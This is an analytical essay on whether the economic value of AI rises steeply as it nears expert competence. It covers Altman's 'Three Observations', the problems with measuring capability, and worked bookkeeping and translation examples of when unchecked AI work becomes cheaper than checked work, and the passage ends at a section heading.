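# Does the economic value of AI rise faster as it nears human-expert competence?

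## What is the claim, and who makes it?

Economists, forecasters and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how its economic value grows as it gets better at paid work. Some expect equal improvements to be worth more and more as a system nears the level of a human expert, because a system that can work without supervision replaces a worker, while a weaker one only helps. Others expect the value to build up task by task, and expect the cost of checking AI's work to keep people involved for a long time. The answer matters for how much it makes sense to spend on building AI, and for whether its effects on jobs and output will come gradually, or late and fast.

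Suppose a bookkeeper paid $400 a day needs five days to close a company's books each month. If an AI system drafts the entries and the bookkeeper spends three days checking and correcting them, the system saves two days, or $800. A better system that closes the books alone saves all five days, or $2,000. Leaving aside the price of the systems and the cost of their mistakes, the better one is worth two and a half times as much. But if checking the drafts takes only half a day, the drafting system already saves $1,800, and working alone adds only $200. The value of moving from drafting to working alone therefore equals the cost of the checking it removes. This calculation leaves out the advantage of scale. The system that works alone can close the books of a thousand companies in a night, while the drafting system's useful output is limited by the bookkeepers' time.

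Real systems in 2026 look more like the drafting one. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten simulated companies. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. Each model attempted every task eight times, but none got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right even once, or more than 2.6% right on all eight tries. *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, by Mercor, the data company behind the test, describes a typical failure in which a model spots a discrepancy early on, then omits or contradicts it in the final journal entry, so checking that entry takes more than a glance. By late November the top score on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* was 71.5%, on a revised set of 100 tasks, but the best models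 still fully completed only a small share of them on the first try.

An older test shows the same gap. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models closed the first month of a real software company's books with balances typically within 1% of a human accountant's. Those accounts are a good draft, but they don't reconcile.

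### The terms

Capability means how well an AI system performs, and the figure depends a lot on the measure. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the accounting criteria but fully solved only 20.1% of the tasks even once in eight tries at each. Its success rate, the share of attempts good enough to use without correction, is therefore at most 20.1%. Economic value is the worth in money of what AI produces or saves. It can mean cost saved, output, benefit to buyers or AI companies' revenue, and these amounts can differ widely. If the system that closes the books on its own sells for $50 a month, the cost saved is $2,000, the AI company's revenue is $50 and the buyer keeps the other $1,950.

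In assisted work, a person uses AI and remains responsible for checking the result. In unsupervised work, the output is used without a person checking each piece. Oversight cost is the human time and money spent instructing, checking and correcting AI. A task or job is partly automated when AI does some of it and people do the rest, including the checking, and fully automated when no human labour remains. Some tasks in a partly automated job can run unsupervised. For example, an AI might post supplier bills without review while the bookkeeper still works out the accruals (costs that belong to this month but are not yet billed).

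A curve is convex if it rises by more with each equal step along the horizontal axis, and concave if it rises by less. A kink is a sudden change of slope, and a jump, or discontinuity, is a sudden change of level. The table gives invented figures for how much an AI bookkeeper saves per year, in thousands of dollars, at five success rates.

| Shape | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
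| Straight line | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Concave | 10 | 30 | 42 | 48 | 50 |
| Convex | 10 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 50 |
| Kink at 80% | 10 | 12 | 14 | 32 | 50 |
| Jump at 85% | 10 | 12 | 14 | 48 | 50 |

All five rows end with a perfect AI bookkeeper saving $50,000 a year, so we can't use that figure to tell which row is true. The last row also isn't convex throughout, because after the jump, the step from 90% to 100% is worth only $2,000 again.

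An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that estimate, the same amount of computation provided nearly three OOMs more effective compute in 2026 than in 2019.

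### Altman's three observations

The best-known statement of the claim comes from *Three Observations*, a short essay on the economics of AI that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published in February 2025.

1. The intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it, chiefly computation and data. Each tenfold increase in resources therefore adds about the same amount of intelligence.
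2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and lower prices lead to much more use. Altman's example is the price per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.
3. "The socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature." Altman concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

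Super-exponential growth is a much stronger claim than convex growth. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, while a super-exponential one multiplies by a rising factor, as in 1, 2, 8, 64. A convex one only has to rise by a larger amount at each step, as in 1, 2, 4, 7. Altman supports his observation about resources with scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate resources to model performance, and his observation about cost with prices. He gives no evidence for his observation about value, and he doesn't say in what unit intelligence is supposed to rise linearly. The unit matters because a straight line on one measure of capability can be a steep curve on another.

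OpenAI's more recent statements are milder. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, tied the company's business to capability in three essays in 2026: *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, *Building abundant intelligence* and *The Work Now Within Reach*. In the July and September essays, she argues that better models make more work worth doing, and that the revenue pays for the next generation of models. This amounts to saying that value rises with capability, which is true of every row in the table above, including the concave one.

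### Three claims that people run together

People who say AI's value will rise sharply near human level may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The convexity claim is that each equal gain in capability adds more value than the last, with no special point on the curve. Altman's third observation is an extreme version. The claim doesn't require AI to work unsupervised. Suppose the time a bookkeeper needs to check one client's accounts is proportional to the AI's error rate, and that she can look after two clients when 30% of the entries are wrong. At 20% she can look after three, and at 10% six. The first ten-point improvement adds one client and the second adds three, though she still checks everything. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a different mechanism, showing that once a model is accurate at single steps, a small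 further gain lets it complete much longer chains of them. If customers pay for finished long tasks, value could rise steeply while scores on short tests level off.

The threshold claim is that value changes suddenly at the level of capability where the cheapest way of doing a task changes, for example from checked AI work to unchecked. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a theoretical version of this claim for whole companies. In its model, better AI at first makes firms smaller, because a human manager can do more with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Past a certain level of capability, the agents can coordinate directly with one another, the usual limits on firm size no longer hold, and the market shifts abruptly towards one giant AI firm. This is an abrupt change in who organises the work, and the value of the work doesn't necessarily jump by the same amount.

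The whole-jobs claim is that the gain comes from replacing workers, whereas the other two claims are about tasks. The usual example is the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a company can hire and brief like an employee who works by computer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected such systems to set off a "sonic boom" in commercial use, in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all work that people can do remotely would at least double the size of the economy, and might multiply it more than tenfold. The estimate relies on remote and non-remote work being good substitutes for each other, which the author infers partly from the shift to home working during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the estimate is right, it covers only the total gain once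 all remote work is automated, not whether that gain would arrive evenly as tasks are automated one by one or mostly at the end.

The threshold claim can hold without the whole-jobs claim. AI might become able to process supplier bills unsupervised this year and accruals in five years, with a small jump in value each time, while the office still employs a bookkeeper throughout. Thousands of such jumps, at different dates in different trades, could add up to a fairly smooth rise in value across the economy.

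### The gradual view

Those who expect gradual change mostly accept that AI that needs no checking would be worth more than AI that does, but they doubt that it will arrive everywhere at once, or cheaply. In the meantime, partial automation already has economic value, and that value may grow steadily. In the experiments behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the value that AI-assisted workers produced rose linearly with the release date of the model they used.

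The main constraint on this account is the cost of oversight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) rejects the assumption that automated capability turns into economic value unconditionally, and treats human steering and verification as the scarce input. It also argues that people learn to check AI by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. A study of accountants, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, offers some early support for the idea that checking is skilled labour. Senior accountants stepped in when the AI system's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. If only experienced people can check well, a cheaper model does little to reduce the cost of checking.

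OpenAI concedes much of this in its own essays. Altman expected a software engineering agent to need "lots of human supervision and direction", and wrote that the world would not change all at once. OpenAI now says that price should be measured as the cost of a successful outcome, including time, retries, oversight and errors. Friar reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, with people still setting the priorities and judging the results. Both camps could cite this report, since agents supply about three quarters of the effort but still depend on people to direct and assess it.

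The argument about slow adoption is easily confused with the one about checking, but it is separate. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). His forecast is about how value grows over time. Value could rise ever more steeply as capability improves and still arrive slowly, if companies take ten years to reorganise around systems that already work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the research Fortune describes, sets out a modest, a substantial and an extreme path to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. Anthropic doesn't say which path is most likely.

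### What depends on the answer

The claim matters most immediately for whether spending on AI makes sense. If each tenfold increase in compute buys the same gain in capability, successive gains might cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Suppose each adds $5 billion a year in value. The first pays for itself in about ten weeks, the second in two years and the third in twenty. If the gains are instead worth $5 billion, $50 billion and $500 billion a year, each pays for itself in about ten weeks. Value that accelerates in this way can therefore justify an investment that looks absurd on a chart of test scores, even if each gain in capability is smaller than the last, provided the value grows fast enough.

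It also matters who receives the value. Altman's observation is about "socioeconomic" value, but investors earn their returns from revenue. In the same essay, he suggests that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that hardly anyone thinks about transistor companies. That would be good for buyers but would weaken his conclusion about investment.

The answer also affects timing. With a convex curve or a high threshold, AI could pass through many levels of capability with little economic effect and then have a large effect within a few years, so figures on jobs and output would give poor warning. *When will AI transform the economy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a little bit mysterious" that models which outdo the median person at hard puzzles haven't replaced office workers in large numbers. Supporters of the threshold view would say the systems haven't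 reached the threshold yet, while supporters of the gradual view would say that checking and reorganising take time. Both sides expect little economic effect before unsupervised work becomes common, so seeing little effect in that period doesn't do much to show which side is right.

Finally, the value of AI feeds back into AI. Better models bring in revenue, revenue buys more compute and data, and these make better models. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of this loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another brings about. The loop through revenue sustains an acceleration on its own if

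(elasticity of output to capability) × (elasticity of capability to training compute + elasticity of capability to data) > 1

where output can mean either a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. The formula assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. If 1% more of both raises capability by only 0.3%, then 1% more capability has to raise revenue by more than 3.3% for the loop to feed itself. Strongly diminishing returns on the technical side need not stop the process, then, if value responds steeply enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their main calibration, partly because they expect it to work more slowly than the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. The elasticity of output to capability is one of five further quantities that somebody would have to estimate in order to include it.

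## On which measure of capability would value be convex?

Estimating how steeply value rises with capability requires a measure of capability, and the choice of measure alone can determine whether the curve bends up or down. The table shows five hypothetical models. Their test scores, capability index scores, training compute and the length of task they can handle all rise together, along with the yearly value of their work.

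| Model | Test score | Index | Task length | Training compute | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 130 | 1 hour | 1 | $10,000 |
| B | 25% | 135 | 2 hours | 3 | $14,000 |
| C | 50% | 140 | 4 hours | 9 | $20,000 |
| D | 75% | 145 | 8 hours | 27 | $28,000 |
| E | 90% | 150 | 16 hours | 81 | $40,000 |

Each five-point step on the index adds more value than the one before, so value is convex against the index. It is concave against task length, because an extra hour is worth $4,000 between A and B but only $1,500 between D and E. It is even more concave against training compute. It is neither convex nor concave against the test score, because a percentage point is worth $267 in the first step, $240 in the second and $800 in the last.

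Relabeling the axis can reshape any increasing curve in the same way. Let V(x) be value as a function of some measure x, and let the new axis be u = g(x), where g is smooth and increasing. The slope becomes V′(x)/g′(x), so value is convex in u whenever that ratio rises, regardless of the curve's shape in x. Choosing u = V gives a straight line, u = ln V gives an exponential, and u = V² gives a square-root curve, which is concave.

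A jump is different. If value leaps from $14,000 to $48,000 at a success rate of 85%, stretching the axis moves the leap sideways but can't close it. A kink survives smooth stretching, though not a stretch with a kink of its own at the same point. So a claim about jumps means the same thing on every measure, while a claim about convexity means nothing until someone names one. (Finding a jump is another matter. New models arrive one at a time, and a steep slope between two releases looks just like a jump.)

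### What one unit means

Gaining a percentage point on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, means solving one more task in a hundred. How much the model has improved to gain that point depends on how hard the tasks are for it. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, compares a benchmark to a sensor that responds most to changes in ability near the benchmark's level of difficulty. Close to 100%, scores barely rise as models improve, so value plotted against a nearly solved benchmark can look convex simply because the scores are bunched together.

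The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On any one benchmark, each further unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes equal gains as equally "impressive" in theory, and warns that other things people care about need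 not be linear in the index.

A time horizon has a more natural unit, an hour of human work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that chance is one half. This measure doesn't track economic value very closely. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each intervention will take longer. The same note cites an OpenAI finding on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success at it.

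The scale is also least reliable at the top, the range that matters most to the argument about near-expert AI. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times; the rest have estimates.

Ho and colleagues link the two scales with the fitted formula

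time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, as in the invented table. A straight line on the index is thus an exponential in hours.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text, and there is no obvious way to convert it into useful work. A drop of one unit means the model gives the correct token about 2.7 times the probability, on a geometric average. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* stresses that loss falls as a power of compute with a small exponent, which looks like steady progress only because both axes of the usual chart are logarithmic. With an exponent of 0.05, for instance, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

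One possible measure is the logarithm of effective compute, where each unit is an order of magnitude (OOM). Effective compute measures what goes into a model, and a tenfold increase in it doesn't mean the model is ten times as capable. Calendar time is an even less direct measure of capability, since developers can make more progress in one year than in another.

None of these scales has a single point for human-expert level either. Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. For that reason, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, calls it "arguably quite objectionable" to put people and models on one axis, and tries four. A model can surpass human experts on one axis while trailing them on another.

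### Does any measure of capability have equal intervals?

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of capability supports claims that value is convex. Such claims need an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Rankings can stay correct despite considerable distortion between what a test measures and what people care about, but intervals can tolerate hardly any.

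Lewis argues that the intervals on the ECI come from the assumed S-curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. Lewis considers the choice of curve fairly minor because the broad picture stays the same. His more serious objection is that the method requires every benchmark's curve to have the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, and nobody has a good reason to believe this. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

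Lewis argues that using time horizons to measure capability leads to an absurd result. METR's figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have added more capability than the entire previous history of computing. This argument relies heavily on intuition. A company whose annual sales more than double in a year also adds more to them in that year than in its whole previous history, but that doesn't make dollars a bad unit for sales. Lewis also offers an explanation: the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with the gap between its difficulty and their ability. If so, equal gains in ability would multiply the horizon by equal factors, and the logarithm of the horizon would be the better scale.

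One reader replied that a straight line on the ECI and an exponential in time horizons are the same result in different units. Lewis agrees, and sees this as the problem, because the data don't show which unit measures capability itself. He accepts that people can roughly compare some gaps in capability, which is enough to rule out absurd scales but not to determine a curvature.

So the objection succeeds against the bare claim that value is convex in capability, or in "intelligence", but it doesn't apply to a curve that plots value against dollars or years. Those units are fixed whatever intelligence turns out to be, so there is a definite answer to whether a second $10 billion of compute brings more value than the first.

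A curve of value against dollars combines how much capability the money buys with how much that capability is worth, so it can't show by itself whether value is convex in capability. The curve also goes out of date as the compute needed for a given capability changes. Ho and colleagues estimate that this compute falls about sixfold a year, with results across model families ranging from no fall to fiftyfold.

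Using calendar years as the measure mixes in even more, because the pace of AI progress also changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures and found that progress had sped up on three of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. (Lewis suspects that newer benchmarks, which separate models more sharply, explain part of this.) If value now grows faster per year than it did in 2023, faster progress could be the whole cause, with each gain in capability worth no more than before.

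### The algebra of Altman's claim

The observations in *Three Observations* can be put on a compute axis in two lines. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, I = ln C, and value is exponential in intelligence, V = e^(kI), then

V = e^(k ln C) = C^k

If value and compute (C) both grow exponentially with I, then value is proportional to C^k, where k is the elasticity of value to compute. Value is convex in I for every positive k, but convex in C only if k is above 1. At k = 0.5, a hundred times the compute brings ten times the value.

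Investment can still be worthwhile when k is below 1. Each additional dollar returns less than the last, so spending stops paying off at some level, but that level may be far above today's. When k is above 1, each additional dollar returns more than the last for as long as the formula holds, and this is the only case in which the formula shows no limit to worthwhile investment.

However, Altman wrote "super-exponential". One such function is V = e^(I²), which equals C^(ln C), so the exponent itself grows with compute. The first tenfold increase in compute then multiplies value by 200 and the second by about eight million, which is implausibly fast. The last column below therefore uses a slower-growing version, e^(I²/10). All columns start from a value of 1.

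| Compute | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | e^(I²/10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 118 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,830 |

The gentle version starts below every other column, and successive tenfold increases in compute multiply it by 1.7, 4.9, 14 and 41. It eventually overtakes every fixed power of compute and becomes convex in dollars too, which would be an argument for ever larger investment. But early on it is almost impossible to distinguish from a curve with a low k, so a few years of data can neither establish it nor rule it out. A weaker reading of "super-exponential" doesn't guarantee the upturn. If the elasticity rose from 0.3 to 0.6 and stayed there, value would be super-exponential in intelligence during the rise but concave in compute throughout.

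Fits by Ho and colleagues suggest that k is roughly 0.62, on the generous assumption that value is proportional to the time horizon. With algorithms held fixed, their capability score rises by 0.168 for each unit of ln C. Multiplying that by 3.69 gives the exponent, so the horizon and value both grow as C^0.62, and ten times the compute would bring about 4.2 times the value. Value is then exponential in the index but concave in compute. To be convex in compute, it would have to grow faster than the horizon raised to the power 1.6. The figure of 0.168 is an average over three families of Meta's Llama models, all older than the reasoning models, and k ranges from 0.44 to 0.74 across the separate families. This evidence is thin, but it shows how far "exponential progress" can be from convex returns on spending.

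### The vertical axis

The choice of what to measure on the vertical axis can also change the curve's shape. Suppose competition keeps the price of a month's accounts equal to the cost of producing them, and AI lowers that cost in equal steps. Buyers together always spend $4,000, so halving the price doubles the number of sets they buy. The benefit to buyers shown below is what they save on the sets they were already buying, plus what the extra sets are worth to them beyond the price.

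| Price per set | Cost saved on the first ten sets | Sets produced | Benefit to buyers | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $0 | 10 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $300 | $1,000 | 13.3 | $1,150 | $4,000 |
| $200 | $2,000 | 20 | $2,770 | $4,000 |
| $100 | $3,000 | 40 | $5,550 | $4,000 |

Cost saved rises in a straight line, output and the benefit to buyers are convex, and total spending is flat. The AI company's revenue has to come out of that $4,000, so it can climb steeply while AI's share of the spending grows, then stop, even as buyers gain more with every step. If a rival sells last year's model at cost, the company can charge only for the difference between the two models, so its revenue depends on the size of its lead. Revenue is measured in a sound unit but can still mislead. One reply to Lewis recommends it as a measure, while noting that if the current trend continued, Anthropic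 would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### Axes on which the question has an answer

For a single task, the best measure of capability is the success rate on a fixed set of work, and the best measure of value is the cost saved after paying for oversight and mistakes. Each percentage point of success adds the same amount of usable work at 60% as at 95%, and the scale requires no theory of intelligence. If savings rise faster near the top of that scale, the cause is the work and how it is checked, not the choice of scale. However, the result holds only for that set of work, so a success rate on bookkeeping can't substitute for one on law.

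For a whole economy, the corresponding comparison is between total output and the share of tasks that AI performs, weighted by what those tasks cost before automation. Investors need to compare revenue with dollars spent on compute, and the test is whether the elasticity of revenue with respect to that spending exceeds 1. For anyone preparing for AI's effects, the right comparison is value against time, but a curve that steepens over the years doesn't show that value is convex against any of the other measures.

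## When does it pay to stop checking the machine's work?

Take one task that a firm needs done over and over, such as coding an invoice or translating a sentence. A person can do it, an AI system can do it while a person checks the result, or the firm can use the AI's result unchecked. Suppose the system costs almost nothing to run and the checker finds every mistake. The average costs are then:

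| Method | Cost per task |
| --- | --- |
| Human only | H |
| AI, checked by a human | R + (1 − p)F |
| AI, unchecked | (1 − p)L |

Here p is the success rate, H the cost of doing the task by hand, R the cost of reviewing one result, F the cost of redoing failed work, and L the loss from an error that gets through. The firm picks whichever method is cheapest. Checked AI beats the human once

1 − p < (H − R)/F

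and unchecked AI beats checked AI once

1 − p < R/(L − F)

The second threshold matters most for the argument about near-expert AI. The firm pays R for every review and saves L − F on each failure the review finds, because it redoes the work instead of suffering the loss. If a review costs $10 and catching an error saves $1,000, checking pays as long as more than one result in a hundred is wrong. H, the cost of doing the work by hand, isn't in the formula, so it doesn't affect when the firm should stop checking.

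Factories have used this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming told them to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts was above k₁/k₂, and none if it was below. Here k₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and k₂ is the extra cost of finding the defect in the finished product, so the ratio is equivalent to R/(L − F). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of his examples. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even point was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad, so the company was wasting nearly all the money it spent on testing. In a department store, a check cost 25 cents and a mistake cost $500, so checking everything paid even though only one transaction in a thousand was wrong.

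The second threshold may also never be reached. In 1985 Papadakis, an inspection specialist, reviewed several manufacturing cases and found that full inspection had saved money where Deming's rule called for it. The aim was to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several of the cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### A translation firm

In *When will AI transform the economy*, Andre Infante gives the example of a firm that translates non-fiction books of 5,000 sentences. A translator paid $60 an hour needs 300 hours to translate a book, or $18,000. Reviewing a machine translation takes 100 hours, or $6,000, plus the time to redo the wrong parts. Each wrong sentence that reaches print costs the firm $50 in lost future business, a figure Infante calls totally arbitrary.

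He doesn't state what redoing a sentence costs. If it costs as much as translating it afresh, which is $3.60, then for a whole book H is $18,000, R is $6,000, F is $18,000 and L is $250,000. The success rate here is the share of sentences that are right. (A success rate for whole books would be useless, since even at 99% accuracy a book has about 50 wrong sentences.)

| Accuracy | Checked AI | Unchecked AI | Cheapest method | Saving | Human hours |
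| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $20,400 | $200,000 | Human only | $0 | 300 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 | Checked | $3,000 | 250 |
| 80% | $9,600 | $50,000 | Checked | $8,400 | 160 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 | Checked | $10,200 | 130 |
| 97% | $6,540 | $7,500 | Checked | $11,460 | 109 |
| 98% | $6,360 | $5,000 | Unchecked | $13,000 | 0 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 | Unchecked | $15,500 | 0 |
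| 100% | $6,000 | $0 | Unchecked | $18,000 | 0 |

On these figures, checked AI starts to save money at an accuracy of one third (Infante puts it at a little over 35%), and unchecked AI becomes cheaper than checked AI at about 97.4%. Between the two thresholds, each extra point of accuracy saves $180 per book. Above the second, each point saves $2,500, about fourteen times as much. But by the second threshold, the firm is already saving $11,534 per book, or 64% of the possible $18,000.

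The 64% figure hardly depends on the arbitrary $50 cost of a printed error. If an error costs $500, the second threshold rises to 99.76%, and the firm has made 66% of the saving before reaching it. As with the bookkeeper, the remaining saving is roughly the cost of the review, so it can be large only if reviewing the task costs a large fraction of what it costs to do it.

### A kink in value and a jump in labour

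The saving per task is the largest of three amounts:

0, H − R − (1 − p)F, and H − (1 − p)L

Plotted against p, these are straight lines with slopes of 0, F and L. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex. The firm changes method where two lines cross, so at that threshold the slope changes but the value doesn't jump. The model therefore supports the convexity claim when capability is measured by the success rate and value by the firm's cost savings.

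Human hours drop abruptly when the firm stops checking. Just below 97.4% accuracy, a book takes about 108 hours of work, 100 to review it and eight to redo the mistakes. Just above that, it takes none, but the finished book has 129 bad sentences instead of being clean. Both methods cost $6,466 at that point, all of it wages with checking and all of it business lost through errors without, so the saving doesn't jump. The firm can therefore dismiss all its translators in a month when its profits barely move.

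Infante describes the second threshold as a "big discontinuity". That is right for labour but not for cost.

The curvature also depends on the scale used for accuracy. Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. With n nines the unchecked saving is H − L/10ⁿ, which is concave in n. The second nine adds $5,300 to the saving per book, the third $2,250 and the fourth $225, so a firm that translates 100 books a year would pay at most $22,500 a year for the fourth. Nines may be the better scale for someone deciding whether to pay for more accuracy, since Infante expects each one to be harder to get than the last. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models the cost of accuracy, which climbs steeply near the top while the labour saved does not. The cheapest choice can therefore be to stop at a middling accuracy and keep people for the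 rest of the work.

### Spot checks and quick checks

Checking only some of the work looks like an obvious way to soften the switch. But if the firm checks a random share s of the sentences, its cost is

s × [R + (1 − p)F] + (1 − s) × (1 − p)L

which is a straight line in s. The lowest point of a straight line is at one of its ends, so the firm should check everything or nothing, and the kink stays where it was.

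Random checks are still useful for finding out the error rate, p. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for how many checks a firm needs. The firm can be 95% sure that p is below the threshold if it finds no errors in about three divided by the threshold checks. For the translation firm, that is about 115 sentences, which take little more than two hours to check. But a system with a 2% error rate, already good enough to use unchecked, would pass that test only one time in ten. If an error costs $5,000, the firm needs to check about 12,500 sentences, or two and a half books, without finding an error.

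This need for proof turns the kink into a jump. Suppose the firm or a client's contract requires checking until accuracy reaches 99%. At that point checked work costs $6,180 and unchecked work costs $2,500, so the saving jumps by $3,680 when checking stops. Any rule or habit that keeps people checking past the break-even point leads to a similar jump in value.

Checking each piece less thoroughly has the opposite effect. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is there within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With L and F also measured in minutes, the best checking time is

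V = κ × ln[(1 − p)/t], where t = κ/(L − F)

for error rates above t, and zero below. The threshold t has the same form as before, with κ in place of R. Lijo's example has κ at 5 minutes, a repair at 10 and an escaped error at 600, which puts t at 0.85%. The checker then spends about 12 minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, six minutes at 3%, and less than one at 1%. Human time shrinks smoothly to nothing. The two cost curves also have the same slope where they meet, so the kink in value disappears as well, although value is still convex.

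Whether checking tapers off gradually depends on how many errors a worker finds in the first minute. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker choosing among the same three methods. If the worker finds the most errors with the first bit of effort, checking tapers off as it becomes less worthwhile. The amount of checking can instead jump between zero and a substantial amount if a little effort turns up almost nothing. Translation probably falls in between, because a skim is enough to catch a garbled sentence, but someone has to read both texts to catch a fluent mistranslation.

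Even where quick checks are worthwhile, a checker may not use them. Lijo had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review drafts containing nine financial figures, and told it the true error rate, the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of a missed error. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, yet in 96% of the reviews the model looked up either every figure or none. It switched from none to all at an error rate between 2% and 5%, close to the break-even rate of 4.5%. The experiment tested only one AI reviewer, so it can't show whether human checkers do the same.

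### Doubtful sentences and expensive errors

So far we have assumed that every sentence is equally likely to be wrong. If the AI can flag the sentences that are more likely to be wrong, the firm can review those and accept the rest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formalises this as a rule that accepts every output above a certain confidence level and sends the others for review, with the level chosen to minimise the total cost of errors and reviewing.

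Suppose the system gets 95% of sentences right and flags a fifth of all sentences as doubtful. Of the flagged sentences, 23% are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. Reviewing only the flagged sentences costs $2,028 per book, and the 20 errors left in the rest cost another $1,000, making $3,028 in total. Checking everything would cost $6,900, and checking nothing $12,500. Reviewing only the flagged sentences also cuts human work from 115 hours to 34, at an accuracy where, in the simple model, people would still check every sentence. As the system improves, it flags fewer sentences, so human hours fall gradually and the curve bends smoothly instead of at a single kink.

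How much checking people can skip depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its mistakes. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on document work from regulated finance. When the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share of output that needed review fell from 100% to 49%, and in most cases no more than 1% of the output was left wrong. But when the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

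Differences in the cost of errors also smooth the curve, if the firm can tell in advance which sentences would be expensive to get wrong. It can stop checking at 97.4% accuracy for sentences where an error costs $50, at 99.76% where it costs $500, and only at 99.976% where it costs $5,000, as with a drug dose. Where an error costs $5, checking never pays, and the firm goes straight from translating by hand to printing the machine's version. The overall saving then has many small kinks, and human work disappears in small steps. If the firm can't tell the sentences apart, only the average cost of an error matters and the single kink returns.

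### Checkers who miss things

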